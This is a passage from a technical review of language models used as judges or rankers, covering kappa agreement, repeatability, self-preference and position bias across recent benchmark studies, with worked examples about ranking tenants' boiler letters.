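Yang and colleagues had no human evaluation, but they re-scored policies from the first pass with a judge that was not used in training. Four tournament versions scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for the best pointwise method. One of the four had scored below all pairs under the original judge, so the order of the methods depends partly on the judge. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, the best tournament version scored 52.5, all pairs 51.7 and the best pointwise method 50.6. The other three tournament versions scored slightly below all pairs.

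Wang and colleagues also did not have people evaluate the trained policies, but two of their benchmarks have known answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the probability reward scored 41.2% and anchors with voting scored 48.6%. On the general-knowledge test MMLU-Redux, the scores were 51.4% and 56.9%, but the policy had scored 55.4% before reinforcement learning, so much of that difference arose because the probability reward made the policy worse. The advantage over the probability reward was less consistent when they trained Qwen2.5-7B instead. On MATH-500, wins within the group scored 48.0%, slightly below the probability reward's 48.8%, while anchors with voting scored 52.6%.

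## How reliability depends on the ranker

An operator choosing a language model to rank boiler letters can test each model in several ways. One test measures agreement with people by checking whether the model ranks letters as tenants do. Another measures correctness. If one letter states the landlord's legal deadline for repairs and another invents a deadline, the model should pick the accurate letter. A third measures repeatability by checking whether the model gives the same verdict when asked the same question again.

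A ranker can have one of these properties and lack another. A program that always picks the longer letter is perfectly repeatable, and tenants who don't know the law may agree with a ranker that chose the letter with the invented deadline.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two raters who guess will still agree on some pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

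Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a tenant and a ranker each judge 100 pairs of letters, and each picks the first letter 50 times. They agree on 80 pairs. Two raters picking at random in these proportions would agree on half the pairs (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5), so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

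Now suppose the first letter is usually the polite one, and the tenant and the ranker each pick it in 90 of the 100 pairs. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they again agree on 80 pairs, kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or −0.11. In all 80 of those pairs they both pick the first letter, so the ranker misses every pair in which the tenant prefers the second.

In the extreme case, every label is the same. RewardBench lists the better response first in every pair, so if a program presents the pairs in that order, chance agreement equals observed agreement and kappa is zero, however accurate the ranker is. Kappa is meaningful only if the order is randomized.

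### Twenty-one rankers on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, used kappa to compare 21 models as pairwise rankers. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. One benchmark was MT-Bench, the expert votes on chatbot answers that Zheng and colleagues had gathered, with 2,391 comparisons. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and its labels record which response is objectively correct. The third was RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs in random order. The table shows the kappas of ten of the models:

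| Ranker | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
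| GPT-oss 120B | August 2025 | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 2026 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 |

Across all 21 models, kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Rankers that match human preferences about equally well can therefore differ greatly in how well they tell a correct response from an incorrect one. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on every benchmark.

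Newer generations of models also improve mainly on JudgeBench, where kappa rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, the same three models scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457.

The models' ranks on MT-Bench mean little on their own. Sixteen of the 21 models had a kappa between 0.43 and 0.49, and with 2,391 comparisons per model, the margin of error is nearly 0.03. On pairs that people didn't call ties, the models agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed with each other about as often, so MT-Bench may leave little room for a better ranker to stand out.

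Norman and colleagues emphasise how far kappa falls below raw agreement. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, raw agreement was 84.9% and kappa was 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels (first, second or tie). But with that chance level, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which they exclude from the raw figure but not from kappa. At the same chance level, a kappa of 0.511 means the model matched the human label on roughly 67% of all pairs. Kappa is still the better summary here, but on MT-Bench it reflects both the correction for chance and the difficulty of recognising when people see no winner.

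All of these figures are for models with their built-in reasoning switched off, so models such as GPT-5.4 might do better in normal use.

### Newer and larger rankers

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether larger or newer models rank more reliably, as one might infer from the table. It compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. The rankers judged pairs from three datasets and graded single answers from a fourth.

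Going from the 1.7 to the 4 billion parameter Qwen3 model raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs where the worse response often looks better. It also clearly raised accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena. No other increase in size in either series made a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. On PandaLM, a set of 894 general comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 77.9% and the largest 76.9%.

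Size may still matter above 4 billion parameters. On LLMBar, accuracy rose by another six points between the 4-billion and 32-billion versions, but Yang, Hou and Yang tested only the differences between neighbouring sizes, and 419 pairs are too few to detect small ones. GLM-5.1, from another developer, scored 90.0% on the same pairs, far above the largest Qwen3. The choice of ranker can matter a great deal, but model size and release date are poor guides to it, and no model was best on all four datasets.

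Long outputs change the usual order of models further. For *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected expert judgments of texts averaging 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and stories. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 matched the experts 46.1% of the time on average, compared with 54.6% for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off. GLM-5.1 did best, at 60.9%. Some of GPT-5.2's errors may be ties, because a tied verdict counted as wrong whenever the experts preferred one text. Even so, a good record on short chatbot answers evidently doesn't carry over to research reports, which several of the training experiments in the previous section asked rankers to judge.

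### Repeatability

Norman and colleagues also gave 16 of the models the same questions three to five times at temperature 0. On a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time, average test-retest reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. Higher temperatures make verdicts less stable. In earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite, rankers repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

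Qwen3 8B was the most repeatable ranker, at 0.992 on MT-Bench, but its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.289, the third lowest, and it had the strongest position bias of all 21 models. Asking it the same question again would rarely have revealed a mistake.

A stricter test is to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had rankers compare six answers to each of 650 questions, judging all fifteen pairs in both orders. They counted the pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, as one policy would for best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

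| Ranker | Conflicting pairs, easy | Conflicting pairs, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

Every ranker was much less consistent on answers from a single model. The rankers were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a ranker tested only on outputs from different models may be much less consistent when all the outputs come from one model.

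The same data give a minimum error rate without human labels. For each question, Feng and colleagues computed the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all thirty to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. If some ranking of the six answers is correct, the ranker made at least that many mistakes. On the hard version, this number averaged 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat, so at least 14% and 22% of their verdicts were wrong.

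Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A ranker that always prefers the longer answer would need no changes to be consistent, but it could still be wrong about half the time. In practice, consistency and accuracy tend to go together. Across thirteen models, the share of conflicting pairs had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2, a later and harder version of RewardBench.

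Twenty graduate students judged the answers to 50 of the questions, and their verdicts also conflicted, on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so these figures measure disagreement between people and can't be compared directly with a model's disagreement with itself. They do show that a single human label gives little certainty when the answers are similar.

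### Criteria and repeated calls

An operator can improve a ranker's rankings without replacing the ranker. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested two inexpensive methods on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2. Each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. The ranker scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and it passed a prompt only if it scored the correct response strictly higher than the other three.

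One method added a sentence to the prompt about what matters for the type of task. For mathematics, the sentence told the ranker to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. The other method asked for eight scores per response and took the average. These are the results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 and two Claude models:

| Ranker | One call | Eight calls | Eight calls and criteria |
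|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 84.8% | 85.8% |

Lail and Markham report a gain of up to 13.5 points, but this compares two different models, Haiku 4.5 with both methods (85.8%) and Sonnet 4.6 with neither (72.3%). Within GPT-5.4, the gain was 11.9 points. Three calls gave about 70% of the benefit of eight. Smaller models gained most from repetition, and GPT-5.4 mini with both methods matched eight plain calls to GPT-5.4 at about a quarter of the price.

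The treatment of ties makes repetition look more helpful than it would be in practice. GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of the prompts with one call and on 4.5% with eight. An operator facing a tie would pick one of the tied responses at random. If every tie was between the correct response and one other, random picks would raise the single-call result to about 82% and the eight-call result to about 84%. The true gain from repetition is therefore between two and ten points.

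The added criteria require little extra computation, but they don't always help. They raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics from 61.2% to 73.2% with a single call, but lowered Sonnet 4.6's from 89.0% to 75.3% with eight calls. The paper doesn't discuss this drop, which is too large to be due to chance alone. An operator should test a criterion with the ranker that will use it.

To stop a ranker from applying different standards to different pairs, Feng and colleagues had it write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. Conflicting verdicts fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed to reach a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%.

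### Why repeated verdicts often add little

Averaging scores helps because a 1-to-10 scale is coarse. If letters B and D both usually get an 8, but B gets a 9 more often, averaging eight calls can reveal the difference. A pairwise verdict already separates the two letters, so repeating it can only correct errors that vary between calls.

Let q be the ranker's chance of judging a particular pair correctly. The majority verdict from three separate calls is correct with probability 3q² − 2q³. If q were 0.7 on every pair, the majority would be correct 78.4% of the time. But if q is close to 1 on most pairs and close to 0 on the rest, the majority verdict will almost always match a single verdict.

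Yang, Hou and Yang estimated the correlation ρ between a ranker's errors on repeated calls at temperature 0.7 to find out which case applies. They modelled q as varying across pairs according to a beta distribution whose spread depends on ρ. On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and around 0.7 for MiniMax. Under this model, three votes at ρ = 0.7 raise a ranker's accuracy from 70% to only 70.4%. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one call, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

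Using several different models doesn't fully solve the problem, since their errors also overlap. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, a panel of three strong models had 24.5% conflicting pairs on the hard questions, compared with 25.0% for its best member alone. A panel of weaker models improved from 41.5% to 40.0%.

Debates between rankers are even less promising. In Yang, Hou and Yang's study, Qwen3-4B debated GLM-5.1 for up to three rounds, and accuracy on LLMBar rose by 24 points to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so the weaker model probably just adopted the stronger one's verdicts. Some of the change may not even come from the debate, because the program recorded an unreadable initial verdict as a vote for the first response and did not log how often this happened. When Feng and colleagues had copies of Qwen3-4B debate in different roles, the share of conflicting pairs on the hard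 questions rose from 38.6% to 65.1%.

### Written reasoning

Evidence is mixed on whether a ranker is more reliable when it writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The open model gpt-oss-120b became more consistent as Feng and colleagues raised its reasoning setting from low to high, though they describe the improvement as minor. On Chen and colleagues' long texts, switching on reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's average from 54.6% to 49.8%. Most of the loss came from the scientific surveys, where its agreement with experts about structure fell from 57.3% to 39.0%. It did slightly better with reasoning on creative writing and research reports.

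Reasoning may also make it less useful to average scores over repeated calls. Lail and Markham note that reasoning could itself reduce the variation between scores, leaving less for averaging to remove, but they switched it off in all their tests.

### Harder questions

A ranker's performance varies from question to question, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how much. Ji and colleagues measured this variation on 15,336 questions. They recorded how often the policy answered each question correctly, then tested how well a ranker ordered the candidates. They scored the ranker by the probability that it places a randomly chosen correct candidate above a randomly chosen wrong one for the same question, so guessing scores 0.5.

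When DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote and ranked the candidates, ranking accuracy started below 0.5 and rose steeply with the share of correct samples. It was halfway between chance and its upper level when 14.7% of the samples were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy reached the halfway point at a higher share of correct samples, 28.6% for multiple-choice questions and 36.9% for open ones.

When every pool contained two correct and six wrong candidates, the curve had nearly the same shape, with its halfway point at 12.2%. A second ranker, Mimo v2.5, also did worse on the questions that DeepSeek seldom answered correctly, so the difficulty isn't limited to a model judging its own work.

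An exception to this pattern is that when Mimo wrote the candidates with its reasoning switched off, DeepSeek ranked them about equally well however rare the correct ones were. To get varied answers, Mimo was prompted to consider a different option each time (A, then B, and so on), and without reasoning it may have argued for whichever option the prompt suggested. Correct answers would then be rare even on easy questions, where a ranker could still recognise them. If so, a low share of correct samples predicts poor ranking only when the question's difficulty is what makes the share low.

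In both selection and training, a ranker is therefore least reliable where a rare good candidate would be most valuable. If a policy solves a hard problem once in fifty attempts, training has to reward that one success, but the ranker may well place that attempt below a convincing wrong answer.

### Must a ranker be able to solve the task?

A ranker doesn't need to be able to solve every problem it judges, so a weak model can help a stronger one. In Guan and Du's tournaments, GPT-5-mini improved the mathematics results of GPT-5.2, a much better solver. Being able to solve a problem also doesn't guarantee that a model will judge it correctly. GPT-4 misjudged the elementary question even though it could answer it correctly.

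Still, much of a ranker's accuracy seems to come from its ability to solve the problem itself. Ji and colleagues took 713 pools in which correct candidates were outnumbered and removed parts of what the ranker saw. Ranking accuracy was 0.684 with both the reasoning and the final answer, 0.655 with the reasoning alone, and 0.654 with the answer alone. A bare answer gives the ranker nothing to check, so it has to recall or work out the solution itself. When they attached each answer to another candidate's reasoning, accuracy fell to 0.482, so the ranking also depends on whether the reasoning supports the answer.

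A ranker that is given a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself. In one part of the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the ranker must decide whether each of 316 long analyses reaches the correct answer. Without a reference, GPT-4o mini was right 40.2% of the time and GPT-5.2 70.9%. With one, they scored 79.8% and 82.3%, so the gap between the old small model and the much newer one shrank from 31 points to less than three. Most of GPT-5.2's advantage as a ranker on this task therefore came from being better at solving the problems.

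References are less useful where no single answer is right. For the scientific surveys in the same benchmark, a reference lowered GPT-5.2's agreement with experts about content from 32.9% to 22.8%, and a rubric lowered it to 20.3%. But on one set of research reports, a rubric raised its agreement from 47.3% to 71.0%. For a boiler letter, the ranker could check a repair deadline against the text of the law, but it would have to judge the tone without help.

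### Self-preference

A ranker may also favour its own writing. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models from 2024 and early 2025 judge one another's answers in pairs, and converted the verdicts to Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. They compared the rating each judge gave its own answers with the average rating those answers received from the other judges. The difference ranged from −38% to +90% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot requests, and from −21% to +56% on a second set of prompts.

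Some models underrate themselves, so self-preference isn't universal. Its relation to capability is also unclear. *UDA* summarises earlier work as finding that larger and more capable models often favour themselves more. But in its own results, the +90% difference was for GLM-4-Flash, a lightweight model, and the −38% was for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested. A positive difference isn't always an error, because the other judges may share a bias.

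Self-preference matters less when one policy writes every candidate, as with the four boiler letters. It matters more when an operator selects among outputs from several models, or when a training reward compares the policy's output with a reference text that another model or a person wrote. It could still affect the ranking of one policy's candidates if the ranker favours the candidate most like what it would have written.

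Self-preference can be hard to distinguish from poor judgment. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a chart by Claude Fable 5.1 that was too cluttered to communicate its point, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

A model that ranks its own cluttered chart above the designer's may be favouring its own work, or it may not recognise clutter as a fault. In the second case, it will draw cluttered charts and also rank them highly, whoever drew them. Asking it to compare the designer's chart with an equally cluttered one from a different model would help to separate the two explanations.

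## Position bias

A ranker comparing boiler letters B and D should pick the same letter regardless of which comes first. If it picks the first letter in both orders, it has picked B once and D once, and at least one of those choices is wrong.

### Two measures that can disagree

When the order of two candidates is swapped, a ranker that must name a winner can pick the same candidate both times, the first slot both times, or the second slot both times. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which it picks the same slot both times. Another common measure is the share of all calls that the first slot wins, which should be one half.

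Suppose an operator tests 100 pairs in both orders. The ranker picks the same candidate both times on 60 pairs, the first slot both times on 20, and the second slot both times on 20. The first slot wins once on each of the 60 consistent pairs and twice on each of the 20 pairs where the ranker always picks it. That gives it 60 + 40 = 100 wins in 200 calls, or exactly half, even though the flip rate is 40%.

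If f is the share of always-first pairs and l is the share of always-second pairs, then

flip rate = f + l

share of first-slot wins = 1/2 + (f − l)/2

If a ranker favors the first slot on some pairs and the second slot on others, the two preferences cancel in the share of first-slot wins, but both raise the flip rate. A high flip rate doesn't prove that the ranker favors a slot, though, because a ranker that picks at random on every call will flip on about half the pairs.

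Some papers use "flip rate" for a measure of repeatability, which isn't comparable with the results of an order swap. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. The flip rate was the share of runs whose verdict differed from the most common one. It averaged 13.6% and exceeded 20% on about a quarter of the questions.

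### Why bias decides the close pairs

Two papers from 2026 add a slot effect to the Bradley-Terry model. They are Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, and Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*. In the form that Cai and colleagues use,

P(B wins when shown first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + b))

P(B wins when shown second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g − b))

Here g is the ranker's estimate of the quality gap between letters B and D, and b is the slot effect, which is positive if the ranker favours the first slot. With b = 1 and a wide gap of 4, B wins 99% of the time when shown first and 95% when shown second, so the order hardly matters. With a gap of 0.2, B wins 77% of the time when shown first and 31% when shown second.

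If the ranker always returns its more probable verdict, the verdict follows the slot only when the gap is smaller than the slot effect, b. The flip rate is then the share of pairs with a gap smaller than b. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 and b is 0.5, the ranker flips on 20% of pairs. If the candidates become more alike and the standard deviation falls to 1, the same ranker flips on 38%.

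This may explain why rankers in the tests by Feng and colleagues contradicted themselves much more often when one model had written all the answers. It also fits an earlier finding by Shi and colleagues (2025), as reported in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between two responses but not on their difference in length.

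Under this model, testing both orders also lets the operator separate quality from position. In an earlier example, a ranker gave letter B a probability of 0.9 when B came first and 0.4 when it came second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Half their sum is the quality gap g, 0.90, and half their difference is the slot effect b, 1.30. Without the slot effect, B would beat D 71% of the time, somewhat more than the 65% from averaging the two probabilities. With only the first order, the operator would know that g + b is 2.20 but not how much of it is quality.

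### Position bias in 2023

To get pairs of similar answers, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice. Three models then compared the answers in both orders:

| Ranker | Consistent | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Part of Claude-v1's preference was for the name "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%.

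The bias appeared even when the model explained its choice in writing. In one case, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and called the first more detailed because it covered dress code and language. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 called the other answer, now in first position, more detailed because it mentioned eye contact and titles.

The effect nearly disappeared when the answers differed greatly in quality. GPT-4 was consistent on 67.5% of pairs when it compared answers by GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, but on 98.8% when it compared answers by GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% on mathematics and coding to 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. Rankers were therefore least consistent on open-ended questions, where developers need them most.

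Norman and colleagues cite similar flip rates, between 25% and 50% across a range of models, from Shi and colleagues and from *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, by Wang, Li and colleagues.

### Position bias in 2026

The strongest models of early 2026 flipped far less often. Norman and colleagues measured bias as the distance between the share of first-slot wins and 0.5. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. The table shows seven of the 17 models for which they also report flip rates:

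| Ranker | Bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 have the same bias, but Kimi K2.5 flips more than twice as often. The bias and flip rate come from separate tests that allowed ties, so neither can be calculated from the other. With forced choices, the flip rate would be at least twice the bias, but Qwen3 8B's flip rate is less than twice its bias.

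The two strongest rankers flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while GPT-4o-mini flipped three times as often. The slot-effect model may explain this difference. Each JudgeBench pair has a correct and an incorrect response, so a ranker that can tell them apart perceives a wide gap. A ranker that can't solve the problem perceives hardly any gap, so its choice depends on the slot.

Better models don't always have less bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a bias of 0.125, about seventy times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Norman and colleagues predicted a bias below 0.05 for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which are built to reason before answering. With their reasoning switched off or limited, only Gemini 3.1 Pro met the prediction.

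### A test on closely matched summaries

Rankers look much less stable when the candidates are similar. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian, keeping each summary to about a tenth of the article's length. Four rankers then each compared all 1,200 pairs of summaries of the same article in both orders, and had to pick a winner each time.

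They also varied whether the article came before the summaries in the prompt, which put it next to the first one, or after them, which put it next to the second.

| Ranker | Article's place | Always first slot | Always second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10.2% | 35.8% |
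| GPT-5-mini | before | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | before | 19.3% | 5.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | after | 11.3% | 12.3% |

The flip rate is the sum of the last two columns, and it ranges from 24% to 53%. For gpt-oss-120b it was about 24% with either layout, compared with 5% when Norman and colleagues tested the same model on MT-Bench. Much of the difference is probably because the candidates here were closer in quality and ties weren't allowed. The flip rate can also disagree with the first slot's win rate. With the article last, the first slot won 49.5% of gpt-oss-120b's calls, which shows almost no overall preference for either slot despite the 24% flip rate.

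In seven of the eight settings, the rankers favoured the summary next to the article, though in one by only a percentage point. Moving the article reversed the bias for three of the four rankers. No layout was best for all four. Putting the article first lowered the flip rate for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini but raised it sharply for DeepSeek-V3.1.

These figures give a rough estimate of the slot effect. If the two calls on a pair are independent, the slot-effect model implies that f / l = e^(2b), whatever the quality gaps. For DeepSeek-V3.1, b is about 2 when the article comes first, so it would pick the first of two equally good summaries 88% of the time. When the article comes last, it would pick the first summary only 35% of the time.

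Zarei and colleagues also checked whether the verdicts that survived a swap formed a consistent ranking, using all 800 groups of three summaries of the same article. The ranker gave stable verdicts on all three pairs in only 117 groups in the worst setting and 365 in the best, so most groups were left with an incomplete ranking. At most 1.7% of these fully stable groups contained a cycle, and four of the eight settings had none. This suggests that the stable verdicts are coherent, but dropping verdicts that change after a swap also tends to remove the close pairs, where cycles are most likely.

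The summaries in pairs that flipped were hardly more similar in wording and meaning than those in stable pairs, which seems to conflict with the idea that position decides the ranking of close pairs. But nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases, so their similarity varied little, and similar texts can still differ in quality if one omits an important fact. Zarei and colleagues interpret position as a fallback that a ranker uses when it detects little difference in quality, which is consistent with the data but not proven by them.

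Their four rankers dated from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better on the same summaries.

### Why one study found almost no bias

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls position bias negligible. In its comparison of methods for reducing bias, the five rankers had position scores of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. All five were models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

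Soumik's test used pairs of identical responses and allowed a tie, so a ranker can pass it by detecting that the texts are the same, without comparing their quality. The rankers that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 would also have looked unbiased on this test, because they returned a tie whenever two answers were identical. Yet one of them favoured the first slot on 75% of similar pairs.

Soumik distinguishes this narrow kind of bias from position sensitivity, the tendency to reverse a verdict when the order changes. For Claude Sonnet 4, combining the verdicts from both orders produced ties on 32.8% of MT-Bench pairs. The model may have called some of these pairs equal both times, but the figure suggests that order has more than a negligible effect.

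### The favoured slot can change

In the summary study, GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot with both layouts. Yagubyan reports that the same model favoured the first response, which won most runs on 21 of 29 questions (72%, p = 0.024).

The evidence for that first-slot preference is weaker than the p-value suggests. Yagubyan randomised the order of the responses, yet GPT-4o-mini gave the same label in all 50 runs on eight questions. If the labels refer to slots, the model ignored the content of the responses on those questions. But if they refer to the responses themselves, the 72% may partly reflect a preference for one model's writing.

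Experiments within a single study give better evidence that the direction of position bias can change. Moving the article within the prompt reversed the bias for three rankers. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three examples of good judgments, it switched from favoring the first slot to favoring the second. Operators therefore have to measure position bias again after changing the prompt.

### Rubrics have positions too

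Scoring letters separately removes candidate order, but a rubric in the prompt still lists its options in some order. Xu and colleagues treat choosing a score from 1 to 5 as a multiple-choice question. They gave six open models the same text with the five score descriptions in ten different orders, so each score appeared twice in each place. An unbiased ranker would pick the score in each place 20% of the time.

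On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option more often than the last (27.8% versus 16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

Changing the order of the rubric options changed the top-ranked candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes probably swapped candidates with nearly equal scores, as with letters B and D, but the rate is high enough to matter for best-of-n. Averaging scores over random orders helped some models, and for these, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. Agreement with human ratings rose mainly for the strongly biased models, so an operator should test the ranker before paying for the extra calls.

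### Swapping the order

The easiest remedy is to tell the ranker not to favour a position, which requires no extra calls. Zheng and colleagues' default prompt included this instruction. When they removed it, along with the request for a short explanation, GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65.0% to 62.5%, so the instruction can't have done much. Randomising the order also requires no extra calls, but the noise it adds averages out only over thousands of comparisons, not over the six pairs of boiler letters.

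The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, as Qin and colleagues did for search results. Soumik measured how this changes agreement with human labels. On MT-Bench, agreement rose by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the model, but no gain was significant after correction for the number of tests. On LLMBar, where the worse response often looks better, agreement fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

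The scoring explains part of this, because some MT-Bench labels are ties but no LLMBar labels are, so a tie can never match the label on LLMBar. An operator who got a tie would pick one of the tied letters and sometimes be right.

When choosing between two candidates, judging them in both orders and picking at random if the verdicts conflict doubles the number of calls without raising expected accuracy over a single call in a random order. When two forced verdicts conflict, exactly one is correct, so a random choice is right half the time, as is a single call in a random order on those pairs.

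The swap is useful because it identifies the verdicts that depend on the order. The operator can then settle those pairs better, for example by preferring the shorter letter, combining the ranker's probabilities from both orders or asking a stronger ranker. In a ranking of many candidates, giving each candidate in such a pair half a point also adds less noise than giving one of them a full point at random.

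A more specific prompt can prevent many of the conflicts. Soumik also combined the order swap with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. Claude Sonnet 4's ties fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

### Letting the ranker answer "equal"

Forced choices don't show how often a ranker has no preference. Suppose it picks letter B in 60% of forced comparisons with letter D. It may have a mild preference for B every time. Or it may prefer B 30% of the time and D 20%, have no preference in the other half, and pick B in 60% of those cases. *BayesJudge* proves that no number of forced choices can distinguish these explanations.

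However, adding an Equal option does not reliably make verdicts more consistent. Zarei and colleagues counted a pair as inconsistent if the ranker reversed its verdict when the order changed or answered Equal in only one of the two orders. When the prompt asked a plain question about overall quality, adding the option increased the share of inconsistent pairs in six of eight settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but another 26.4% were Equal in only one order. With the same layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one pair, yet its inconsistency rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so offering the option can change a model's other answers.

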